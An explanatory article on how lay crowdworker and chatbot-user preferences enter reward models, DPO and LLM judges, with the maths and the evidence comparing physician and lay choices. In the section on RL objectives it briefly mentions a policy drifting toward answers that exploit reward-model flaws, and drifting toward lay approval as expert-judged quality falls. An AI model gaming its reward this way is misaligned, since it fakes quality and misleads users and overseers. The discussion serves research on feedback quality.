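# How lay preferences pass from crowd preference data into AI feedback

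## What is AI feedback, and where could lay preferences enter it?

AI feedback is a training signal that a language model gets from another model. Developers use it in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. A raw model has learned only to predict the next word across a very large body of text. For example, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a large open model is given the opening words of a sentence about the American president in 2006. It supplies the name and then continues with text about treaties and calendar facts.

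Developers therefore train the raw model to imitate example answers, then tune it on judgments about which of several answers is better. This tuning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the judgments, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model does.

Many of the human judgments came from crowdworkers and ordinary chatbot users. They are usually lay raters, meaning they have no professional training in the subject of the answers they compare. An expert rater, such as a physician judging medical advice, has that training. One worry about AI feedback is that the models that now do the judging have learned lay priorities from people's choices and apply them to medicine, law or counselling.

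### One question, two answers

In an invented example, a user asks what to do about a headache that has lasted three days and that ibuprofen barely helps. Answer A has four fluent paragraphs on common types of headache, on water, sleep and screens, and on how other painkillers work, with a warm closing line, but it doesn't mention warning signs. Answer B has four sentences. It advises the user to keep to the dose on the packet, asks about sudden onset, fever, a stiff neck or blurred vision, and recommends urgent care if any of these is present and a doctor's appointment if none is. A lay rater might well pick A because it looks complete, and a physician might pick B because it checks for dangerous causes first. It would take data to know whether real raters divide this way.

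Developers ask for comparisons because judging replies is easier than writing them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, notes that tone or safety is hard to capture in a single correct reply, but people can often say which of two replies is better. A rater who sees two replies side by side and picks one has made a pairwise comparison. If the instructions name no criteria, the pick is an overall preference, given without reasons.

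Early work on Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point preference scale with no tie, other interfaces use five points with a tie in the middle, and some products record only a thumbs up or down. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book that, in practice, almost everyone reduces comparisons to one chosen and one rejected answer. Meta included the strength of each preference as an extra term in training Llama 2, but dropped the term for Llama 3 after its benefit shrank. A standard crowd preference record therefore contains a question, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, but not the rater's occupation or the reason for the choice.

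### From comparisons to a score

A reward model turns such records into a numerical score for any answer. Developers usually build one by taking a language model, removing its output layer and adding a layer that returns a single number. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects the scores to the comparisons. Write r(A) for the score of answer A to a given question. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

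The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged. If seven of ten lay raters choose A, the lead that fits their choices is the natural logarithm of 7/3, or about 0.85. If seven of ten physicians chose B, A would trail by 0.85.

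Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it minimises the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is 0.69 when the two answers have equal scores, 0.13 when the chosen answer scores two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower.

The formula uses the same scoring function r for every rater. Liu and colleagues point out that this treats all annotators as sharing one preference mechanism, although they differ in expertise, attention and values. A common fix gives each rater a number β and sets the probability at σ(β(r(A) − r(B))), so that a reliable rater's choices follow the scores closely and an unreliable rater's are more random. But for any positive β, the answer with the higher score is still the more likely choice. If a physician consistently prefers B and a lay rater consistently prefers A because they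 value different things, no pair of positive βs can fit both of them.

### From a score to the model's behaviour

The policy is the language model in training. In RLHF the policy generates an answer to the headache question, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

expected r(y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

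where y is an answer, π is the policy and π₀ is a frozen copy from before this stage. The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from that copy, and τ sets the price of moving. Without the penalty, the policy may drift toward answers that exploit flaws in the reward model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same target without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues derive it in a few steps. The policy that maximises the expression above satisfies π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/τ) / Z, where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities for that question sum to one. Solving for the score gives r(y) = τ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + τ log Z. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only a difference of scores, so Z cancels:

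r(A) − r(B) = τ [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))].

Substituting this into the logistic function gives a loss that contains only the probabilities from the policy and its frozen copy. A developer can then train the policy directly on the chosen and rejected answers, so lay preferences can influence it without a reward model.

By the same algebra, a mild preference can have a large effect. If A leads B by 0.85, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(0.85/τ). At τ = 1 the factor is 7/3, which matches the raters' 70/30 split. At τ = 0.1 it is nearly 5,000, so a seven-in-ten majority can become a near-certainty.

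### Putting a model in the rater's place

A model judge is a language model that has been fine-tuned or prompted to compare or score answers. For the headache question, it would receive the user's message, both answers and some instructions. Lambert reprints an influential prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. It tells the judge to consider factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to let length influence the verdict. It doesn't mention who is asking or whether a professional standard applies. A judge following this prompt could favour answer A for its depth and detail, or B for its accuracy if it counts the missing warning signs as an error.

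Such prompts are common. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) criticise the use of judges without saying much about the intended audience or field. They propose a checklist on which users of a judge must state, among other things, whose values the criteria embed. A developer can be more explicit by writing a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge uses to score an answer item by item. For the headache, one item might read "asks about sudden onset, fever or a stiff neck".

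Much of the appeal of model judges is their low price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, while a label from a model costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he says that human data have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. Whether human data have low bias depends on whose judgment is the standard. If lay raters share a leaning that physicians lack, collecting more lay labels will not average it away.

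### The first systems

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, introduced RLAIF but used AI labels only for harmlessness. The team wanted to train an assistant to turn down harmful requests without using human labels for harm. They gave a feedback model a conversation, two candidate responses and one of 16 written principles, and used the probabilities it assigned to options (A) and (B) as the label. This produced 182,831 comparisons. For helpfulness, they kept 135,296 comparisons by people recruited mainly through the online labour marketplaces Upwork and MTurk, and they trained a single reward model on both sets. A question about a headache would most naturally have counted as helpfulness, so crowdworkers would still have decided between A and B.

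Bai and colleagues usually used a pretrained model without preference tuning as the feedback model. In one variant, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, and there they used a model already trained with RLHF on the crowd's helpfulness labels.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google, was the first to compare human and AI labels directly. The team trained one policy on human labels (RLHF) and one on AI labels (RLAIF), and asked human evaluators to rank the results against a baseline without reinforcement learning. On summaries of Reddit posts, evaluators preferred the RLAIF policy to the baseline 71% of the time and the RLHF policy 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%, and neither policy had a significant advantage when compared head to head. For harmless dialogue, evaluators rated 88% of the RLAIF policy's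 responses harmless, against 76% for RLHF. The team also tried a version of RLAIF with no reward model, in which the AI judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. Evaluators preferred its summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time.

This is parity in human approval, on tasks that required no professional knowledge. Lee and colleagues warned that the judge's biases could pass into its labels and grow stronger in the policy. They held that labels from carefully trained human experts should remain the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law.

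Their judge, a version of Google's PaLM 2, had been trained to follow instructions, but not with reinforcement learning. Human preferences still shaped its feedback slightly, because for each task the team chose the prompt that made the judge agree most often with existing human labels. On summaries, this raised agreement from 76.1% to 78.0%. A developer can therefore bring a judge's verdicts somewhat closer to those of a group of raters without training it further.

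### Four routes for lay preferences

Lay preferences enter AI feedback most directly through a reward model fitted to crowd comparisons. This is ordinary RLHF, and strictly speaking the feedback is human in origin, but Bai and colleagues observe that the reward during training already comes from a model rather than from immediate human oversight. If most crowdworkers liked answers such as A, the reward model can score later headache answers accordingly without anyone reviewing them.

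Developers can also fine-tune a judge on crowd comparisons so that it returns a verdict in words instead of a score. Lambert lists several purpose-built judges, including Prometheus and Auto-J, and finds that few documented training recipes use them. Such a judge learns lay preferences from fine-tuning only if lay raters supplied its training labels.

Lambert thinks that most developers don't need to train their own judge, since the leading language models are already trained extensively for that work. Lay preferences can then enter less directly, when a developer prompts a general chat model to act as judge and that model was itself tuned on crowd preference data. The step-by-step variant of Constitutional AI was an early example. The crowd's comparisons were used to train the model to answer, not to judge, so lay preferences affect the feedback by this route only if the leanings the model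 learned for answering carry over to judging.

The last route is reuse, in which someone publishes a dataset of a judge's labels and other developers fit reward models or policies to it. Lee and colleagues describe fitting a reward model to AI labels as a form of distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. A developer who reuses labels may never hire a rater or prompt a judge, but their model can still pick up any leaning the first judge had. A dataset that contains only pairs of chosen and rejected answers doesn't record the judge's prompt or whose preferences shaped the judge.

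### The claim as a chain

On any of these routes, the claim that AI feedback carries lay priorities into specialist fields has four links, and each could fail.

1. Lay and expert preferences differ. If physicians also choose A, or lay raters also choose B, there is no distinctively lay preference to pass on.
2. The feedback model learns the lay preference. It may not, if the crowd's picks on such pairs were close to random or if other training outweighed them.
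3. The feedback model applies the preference in specialist fields. A model that learned from comparisons of recipes and travel plans may score medical answers by other standards, and a rubric can override what it learned.
4. The policy follows. The KL penalty may hold it back, or a second reward for factual accuracy may pull the other way. The outcome that would confirm this link is drift toward lay approval: a change in the policy that raises lay approval while expert-judged quality stays flat or falls. If both rise, the policy has simply improved.

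Evidence for one link is not evidence for the next. For example, a judge might side with lay raters on headache questions because of its pretraining text. The second link would then fail, even though the verdicts match what the claim predicts. The full claim is also less certain than each link. If each of the four links had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold would be about 41%.

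### Percentage agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters choose the same answer. Lee and colleagues report 78% agreement between their judge and the human labels for summaries, and compare it with an earlier estimate of 73–77% between people. They computed the judge's figure on pairs for which the human annotator had reported high confidence, so the two figures may not cover equally hard cases. High agreement also shows only that the judge matches the people who made the labels, so if those people were lay raters, it is not evidence of medical quality.

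Some agreement arises by chance. Two raters who toss coins over pairs of answers will agree half the time, and two who both lean toward one kind of answer will agree more often than that even if they never read the same details. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose a physician and a model judge each compare the same 100 pairs of medical answers. Each pair has one fuller answer and one more cautious answer, like A and B.

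| | Judge picks fuller | Judge picks cautious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician picks fuller | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Physician picks cautious | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The physician and the judge agree on 60 + 10 = 70 pairs, or 70%. Given how often each picks the fuller answer, they would agree by chance on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 of the pairs. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.21, which is low. Of the 30 pairs where the physician prefers the cautious answer, the judge agrees on only 10.

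Kappa depends on how the researcher codes the choices. Many studies show the answers in shuffled order and record only "first" or "second". Each rater then picks "first" about half the time, so expected agreement drops to 0.50 and the same 70 agreements give a kappa of 0.40. This kappa corrects for agreement from random guessing, but not for agreement from a shared bias, such as a preference for the fuller answer.

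## Who made the comparisons that reward models and judges learned from?

The claim that AI feedback carries lay priorities holds only if lay raters made the original comparisons. The papers accompanying several public datasets describe how the teams recruited and instructed raters. If raters follow a developer's instruction to put helpfulness before accuracy, their choices reflect the developer's priorities as well as their own.

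### Contractors and crowdworkers in 2022

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions, learned from about 40 contractors hired through Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how they were screened. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers, wrote replies to delicate prompts, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The team compared the flags and rankings with its own and set a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. None of the criteria concerned knowledge of a profession or academic subject. Still, 17 of the 19 contractors who answered a survey had an undergraduate or master's degree. None had a doctorate, and the published results don't give the fields they studied.

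OpenAI told the contractors who labelled training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A much more helpful answer could still be rated above a slightly more truthful one, except in high-stakes areas such as therapy and medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, contractors were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

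A contractor labelling training data might therefore have picked the fuller headache answer because the instructions favoured helpfulness, and a physician with the same instructions might have picked it too. The screening also favoured people who ranked answers the way OpenAI's researchers did. Ouyang and colleagues write that the procedure aligns the model to the preferences of their labellers and researchers, and they don't claim to capture broader human values.

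The contractors largely shared those preferences. When the team split them into five groups and trained reward models on four, the models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups used in training.

Anthropic gave its raters more freedom. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the crowdworkers who produced the company's public preference dataset, often called HH-RLHF. Anthropic invited experienced US-based workers on MTurk and found that roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. It kept those who held sophisticated and varied conversations with the model, because it guessed that people who write well also judge answers well. It later vetted workers on Upwork with a similarly light process.

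These raters largely used their own intuitions about what "helpful" meant. Anthropic told them that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. They agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of comparisons. Of the early datasets, this one comes closest to a record of unguided lay preference. Anthropic took this approach because it expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. It therefore looked for tasks that were as familiar as possible, a description that fits clinical advice poorly.

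### Votes from the public

On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, the person who asks the question also judges the answers. The site shows replies from two anonymous models, and the user votes for one, declares a tie or marks both as bad. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they chose this format because they could not expect so many different people to apply one grading rubric consistently. They anticipated that users would mainly be hobbyists and researchers who like to try new language models.

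The site had about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) gives a later total of over 3 million. Anyone can vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses the public log of votes. The only information it holds about a voter is an identifier derived from a network address, so nobody can tell which votes came from physicians.

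Chen and colleagues also found that the public's standards rose. On 14 pairs of models that had not changed, the share of "both are bad" votes went from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Records of chosen and rejected answers keep only the votes that picked a winner, so the change in standards should affect them less than it affects absolute ratings.

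Papers on preference data often use "expert" loosely. To check the quality of Arena votes, Chiang and colleagues asked "experts", who were Berkeley graduate students, to relabel a sample of comparisons and check the facts with a search engine. The public's votes matched the students' 73–83% of the time, and two students matched each other 79–90% of the time. The team attributes most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. This comparison shows what a careful reader catches in a few minutes, which may differ from what a physician or lawyer would catch. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) counts 58 people, mostly graduate students, as expert-level raters because they are more skilled than average crowdworkers. MultiPref, another preference dataset, also has "expert" crowdworkers, but the label alone doesn't make them experts on medical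 or legal questions.

The same caution applies to the data that Arena released in 2025, which include human-140k and a smaller set, expert-5k. For *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined these releases with NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset. They describe the original labels as mostly the judgments of general users and make no exception for expert-5k. A language model classified 7,034 of the 103,575 questions they collected as medical, or about 7%, and physicians then relabelled those. So the public directly influences medical answers through only a small share of the votes in these datasets. Any wider influence would require a reward model to apply what it learned from other subjects to medicine.

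### HelpSteer and its specialists

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets gradually moved towards closer supervision and, in part, towards specialists. For the first, *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 US-based contractors rated answers through Scale AI. For its successor, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five raters judged most pairs. Each rater first scored both answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then chose the better answer, stated how much better it was and wrote a reason. This is more structured than an Arena vote because the rater has to consider correctness before choosing.

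The team then cleaned the labels by keeping the three most similar verdicts on each pair and dropping pairs where even these three differed widely or the average verdict was close to zero. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily.

This kind of cleaning removes careless labels, but it can also remove informed dissent. If three lay raters prefer the fuller headache answer and a fourth, a nurse, strongly prefers the one that asks about warning signs, cleaning removes the nurse's label as an outlier. The pair then enters the dataset as if the raters had been unanimous, so kappa can be high after cleaning even when a professional objected.

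HelpSteer3, the next dataset in the series, has more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report different entry requirements for its four parts:

| Part | Comparisons | Share | Entry requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 46.0% | No specialist requirement |
| Code | 8,857 | 21.9% | Work experience in software engineering |
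| Multilingual | 8,063 | 19.9% | Fluency in the language |
| STEM | 4,918 | 12.2% | Degree in a relevant subject |

The raters for code and STEM come closest to expert raters, and they supplied about 34% of the comparisons. Fluency in Korean helps a rater judge Korean prose, but it is not professional training in the subject of the answer. None of the dataset's four parts is reserved for medicine, law or counselling. A reward model trained on the whole dataset combines lay and expert judgments.

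NVIDIA's researchers have also trained judges on these data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on the written reasons in HelpSteer2, and the HelpSteer3 team trained judges on its own data.

### UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4

The ratings in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset from October 2023, came from GPT-4 instead of human raters. Wang, Zeng and colleagues describe this as a response to the poor quality of earlier crowd labels. But human preferences had already shaped GPT-4, which *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) classes as a preference-tuned model. OpenAI has disclosed much less about the people who rated answers for GPT-4 than about InstructGPT's contractors.

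The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, then fitted a reward model to UltraFeedback's labels, with "uf" for UltraFeedback in its name, and used DPO to train a policy, Tülu 2, directly on the same labels. Mire and colleagues included both among the 17 reward models they tested. Tülu 2 counts as a reward model because a DPO policy also implies a score for each answer.

The lineage runs from OpenAI's human raters to GPT-4, then to UltraFeedback, and then to Tülu 2 and the reward model. It is well documented that GPT-4's verdicts passed down this line, but this does not show whether those verdicts reflected the taste of OpenAI's raters.

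Reward models don't necessarily learn much from such labels. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite a test in which a small Llama model, trained on either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, scored below 55% on the difficult chat comparisons in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Guessing would give 50%. They cite noise in the labels as the explanation. On such difficult comparisons, a reward model may learn very little of any preference, lay or otherwise.

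According to Wang, Zeng and colleagues, GPT-4's judgments also determined which answer counted as correct in some of RewardBench's difficult comparisons. A reward model that shares GPT-4's preferences therefore has an advantage on those items, and its score partly measures resemblance to GPT-4.

### The Skywork collection, with labels from people and models

Many strong open reward models were trained on the Skywork preference collection. Wang, Zeng and colleagues list HelpSteer2, Magpie, OffsetBias and WildGuard among its sources, and report that it combines human and language-model labels. Scale AI's contractors rated the responses in HelpSteer2, so the language-model labels must come from the other sources.

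*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studies four reward models trained on the collection's second version, two built on Google's Gemma 2 and two on Meta's Llama 3. It also counts which features are over-represented among the chosen answers, which it calls human-chosen throughout. Because language models chose some of those answers, the counts describe a blend of human and machine preferences. They can show what a reward model had the opportunity to learn, but we can't attribute it to the crowd without first separating the answers people chose from those language models chose.

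### What laboratories disclose

Commercial developers publish much less about their raters. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey last updated in September 2025, examined the public documentation for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Most developers explain the format of their preference data, such as whether raters compare answers or edit them, but give little detail on how they select and train raters or how raters' backgrounds might affect the results. Chalkidis finds that recent documents are less transparent than older ones. Mire and colleagues also report that information about who labels most reward datasets is limited.

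Some evidence suggests that specialists now make a larger share of the comparisons. Wang, Zeng and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, directly or through vendors, even though they had the strongest language models. This hiring doesn't show how many comparisons the specialists make, in which fields, or whether their work trains a reward model or only tests the finished product.

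Ant Group, the Chinese technology company behind *ClinAlign*, published far more precise figures in 2026. It employed 111 physicians for a total of 632 hours at $24 an hour, or a little over two dollars per medical question. At that price, cost alone doesn't explain why anyone would use lay raters for a dataset of this size, but Lyu and colleagues still consider physicians' time too expensive for much larger ones.

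Developers also train on problems with outcomes that a program can check. The program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs its code against tests, so no rater has to express a preference. According to Chalkidis, the French developer Mistral states that it limited this stage of training for its reasoning model Magistral to problems with verifiable solutions. The more of a judge's training comes from such problems, the less lay preferences can shape it. But a program can't check whether advice about a headache had the right emphasis. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that even the developers of these methods stress the need for human feedback where answers are hard to verify.

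Training on lay data is documented for some open reward models and judges, such as those fitted to HelpSteer3, which has a large general part. For the closed commercial models that many developers now prompt as judges, it is only inferred, because their mix of lay comparisons, specialist labels, AI labels and checkable problems is mostly unpublished. The inference is strong for 2022 models, because OpenAI and Anthropic described their raters at the time, but weaker for 2026 models, because specialist labels and checkable problems may now outweigh the lay comparisons.

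## How often do lay people and experts prefer different answers?

The most direct evidence comes from medicine. For *ClinAlign*, Lyu and colleagues had three physicians independently label each of the 7,034 medical pairs from Chatbot Arena and HelpSteer3. A question counted as medical if a responsible answer would require clinical or biomedical knowledge. All three physicians agreed on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest. Physicians matched the original user label 60–64% of the time.

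At first sight, physicians seem to agree with users more often than with each other. But it is harder for three people to be unanimous than for two to agree. On a unanimous pair, any two of the three physicians agree. On a pair that splits two to one, only one of the three possible pairings agrees. The probability that two physicians agree is therefore

0.552 + 0.448 / 3 ≈ 0.70.

Two physicians agree on about 70% of pairs, while a physician and a user agree on 60–64%. This gap of 6 to 10 percentage points is small compared with the roughly 30% of pairs on which two physicians disagree.

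### Ties may explain part of the gap

Lyu and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.47 for the three physicians, which seems too high for a plain choice between two answers. If the physicians chose A and B equally often, expected agreement would be 0.50. With observed agreement of 0.70, kappa would then be (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. If they favored one label, expected agreement would be higher and kappa lower. A kappa of 0.47 requires expected agreement of about 0.44, which would result if the physicians used a third label, such as "tie", for about 7% of judgments. A graded scale that gives partial credit for near misses could also raise kappa.

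Lyu and colleagues don't report how they handled ties in the user labels or which labels the physicians could use. Some Arena votes don't pick a winner. If the dataset kept those votes and the physicians nearly always chose a side, nearly every tied vote would count as a mismatch, even though the user had expressed no preference for a physician to contradict. If users who did pick a winner matched physicians 70% of the time, ties making up 9–14% of user labels would then be enough to create the whole gap. If Lyu and colleagues dropped ties before comparing the labels, ties can't explain the gap.

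### Noise or different priorities?

Lyu and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that clinical and lay preferences differ systematically, but noisier user labels would also produce it. Both groups might prefer the same answer in each pair after careful thought, but sometimes pick the other by mistake. Two physicians would then agree 70% of the time if each picked the better answer about 82% of the time, and users would match a physician 60–64% of the time if they picked the better answer 66–72% of the time. Lay people and physicians would have the same priorities, and users would only be less careful or less able to spot errors.

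*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, includes a small test of how consistent lay choices are. Participants recruited online compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when the original preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight. Some of the changes may not have been full reversals, because participants could also choose "about the same".

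The ten participants repeated their own choices about as often as two physicians agreed with each other. In the simple model of random mistakes, a rater who repeats 68% of their choices picks the better answer 80% of the time and would match a physician on about 69% of pairs, which is above the 60–64% in *ClinAlign*. Random mistakes could explain the entire gap only if the original users were less consistent than the ten participants, repeating just 55–60% of their choices.

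*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of clinicians' votes on medical answers, states that visitors to the general Arena typically spend only a few seconds on a preference. The clinicians took a median of 55 seconds and an average of two and a half minutes. Comparing quick lay votes with slow expert votes measures effort as well as training. The 68% is also a rough estimate. The plausible range would be about 57% to 79% even if the 75 comparisons were fully independent, and they may not be, because ten people supplied all of them.

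At the opposite extreme, suppose users were as consistent as physicians and the whole gap came from pairs on which the two groups prefer opposite answers. Users would match a physician 70% of the time on ordinary pairs and 30% of the time on these reversed pairs. For overall agreement to fall to 60–64%, 15–25% of the pairs would have to be reversed. The ClinAlign figures are therefore compatible with true reversals on anywhere from none to a quarter of the medical pairs. These calculations treat all pairs as equally hard, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

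Lay raters also have individual tastes. A user who always likes short answers will make the same choice a week later and may still disagree with a physician, but other users may prefer long answers. These differences lower agreement on single labels but largely cancel out when a reward model learns from thousands of people. Of these sources of disagreement, only a bias that lay raters share could make AI feedback favor lay preferences over expert ones.

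The Arena voters also differed from the physicians in having asked the questions themselves. A user who wanted a quick check on a dose knows that a long explanation didn't help, while a physician reading the exchange later has to guess what the user wanted. Part of the gap in preferences may therefore come from who asked the question rather than from medical training.

### What would separate them

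The direction of the disagreements would help distinguish random error from a shared bias. Suppose physicians choose the more cautious answer on 70% of pairs. Users with the same priorities who made more random errors would choose it on between 50% and 70% of pairs, because random errors pull any rate toward 50%. Random error could not explain users choosing the cautious answer on only 40% of pairs. It also could not explain users choosing the longer answer on 75% of pairs when physicians choose it on 60%. A finding that users choose cautious answers "less often than physicians" would therefore not be enough without the rates. Lyu and colleagues don't report which way users and physicians differed on caution, length or anything else.

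Researchers could also collect several lay labels for each pair and compare the lay majority with the physicians' majority. If the lay majority moves toward the physicians' as more people label each pair, the original gap was mostly noise. If it settles on a different answer, lay people share a preference that physicians lack.

*What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, reports a similar test that used ratings instead of choices. On its "Soothe" scale, agreement was 0.80 between experts but only 0.27 between lay raters. (The first figure is a kappa and the second is a different reliability statistic, so they are only roughly comparable.) Agreement between the average lay rating and the average expert rating was 0.53. Individual lay ratings were therefore very noisy, but averaging them recovered a good part of the expert judgment. The remaining disagreement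 could be leftover noise or a real difference in what the two groups noticed.

### What experts and lay users ask for

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked experts and lay people what they look for in an answer, which agreement rates can't show. They interviewed five dietitians and five people who had received nutrition advice, and five mathematics teachers and five people who had received tutoring. Each participant read three requests to a chatbot in their field, such as a request for dietary advice from a person with Crohn's disease, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three AI-generated answers to each request and revised or added to their criteria.

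The dietitians drew on professional standards. For a breakfast question, one wanted cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value for fibre. A lay participant wanted the answer to list every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. For weight loss, a dietitian ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, while a lay participant asked for examples of foods high in protein and low in sugar. Szymanski and colleagues conclude that experts focused on what information an answer should provide and lay users on how it should present that information.

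Their counts partly support this. The table gives the average number of criteria on selected topics, before and after participants saw the model answers.

| Field and topic | Experts, before | Experts, after | Lay users, before | Lay users, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition: diet safety | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nutrition: follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Nutrition: food suggestions | 2.2 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
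| Nutrition: visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Maths: mathematical concepts | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Maths: reasoning and justification | 5.6 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Maths: visual formatting | 0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The lay users wrote no criteria about diet safety at either stage, and they never asked for follow-up questions before seeing the answers. This resembles the invented headache example, in which the physician prefers the answer with questions about warning signs. On other topics, the groups were hard to tell apart. In mathematics, both cared most about reasoning and justification and initially wrote the same number of criteria about it.

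No expert in either field mentioned formatting before reading the answers, but afterwards the experts wrote about as many formatting criteria as the lay users. An expert who makes pairwise comparisons also reads finished answers, and so works under the conditions that drew attention to formatting. The two groups did not converge on diet safety. Dietitians wrote more criteria about it after reading the answers, while lay users still wrote none.

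These counts come from 20 people, and nobody in the study chose between answers. A lay user who writes no safety criterion may still reject an answer that recommends a diet they recognise as dangerous. Two people with different lists of criteria can also pick the same answer for different reasons. The study suggests what a shared lay bias might consist of, but it can't show how often that bias changes a choice.

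### Is expert preference a sound standard?

So far the physician's choice has been the standard for judging the lay choice, which is reasonable only if physicians choose on clinical grounds. On MOOVE, an online evaluation platform, clinicians compare two anonymous answers to a clinical question and rate each from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 26,804 of these comparisons, made by more than 700 clinicians in over 28 countries, and argues that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for safety.

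For 5,168 comparisons, there was enough data to compare each clinician's choice with the same clinician's ratings. The paper reports how often clinicians rated the answer they chose worse than the one they rejected, and how often they rated it no better. The remaining columns are calculated by subtraction.

| Criterion | Chosen answer rated better | Both rated equal | Chosen answer rated worse |
|---|---|---|---|
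| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that the chosen answer was no safer than the other in 46% of comparisons, and that in 19.8% it had no advantage on any of the safety criteria. In most of these cases, the two answers were rated equally. If two answers are equally safe, a clinician has good reason to pick the clearer one. When the harmlessness ratings differed, clinicians chose the less harmful answer 93% of the time, and when the accuracy ratings differed, they chose the more accurate one 97% of the time. On this reading, preference and safety rarely conflicted outright. However, the same clinician gave both the preference and the ratings, and may have rated an answer more generously because they already liked it, so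 the true rate of conflict could be higher.

Elhassan and colleagues also tested how well different features of the answers predict the clinicians' choices. They scored their statistical models by McFadden's pseudo-R², where 0 here means no better than a coin toss and 1 means perfect prediction. The model using accuracy and harmlessness ratings scored 0.551, which means it gave the clinicians' actual choices a typical probability of 73%. The model using three "surface" features (length, clarity and completeness) scored 0.588, or 75%, and the model using all the features scored 0.731, or 83%. Whether an answer refused the request or referred the user elsewhere explained almost nothing (0.0002).

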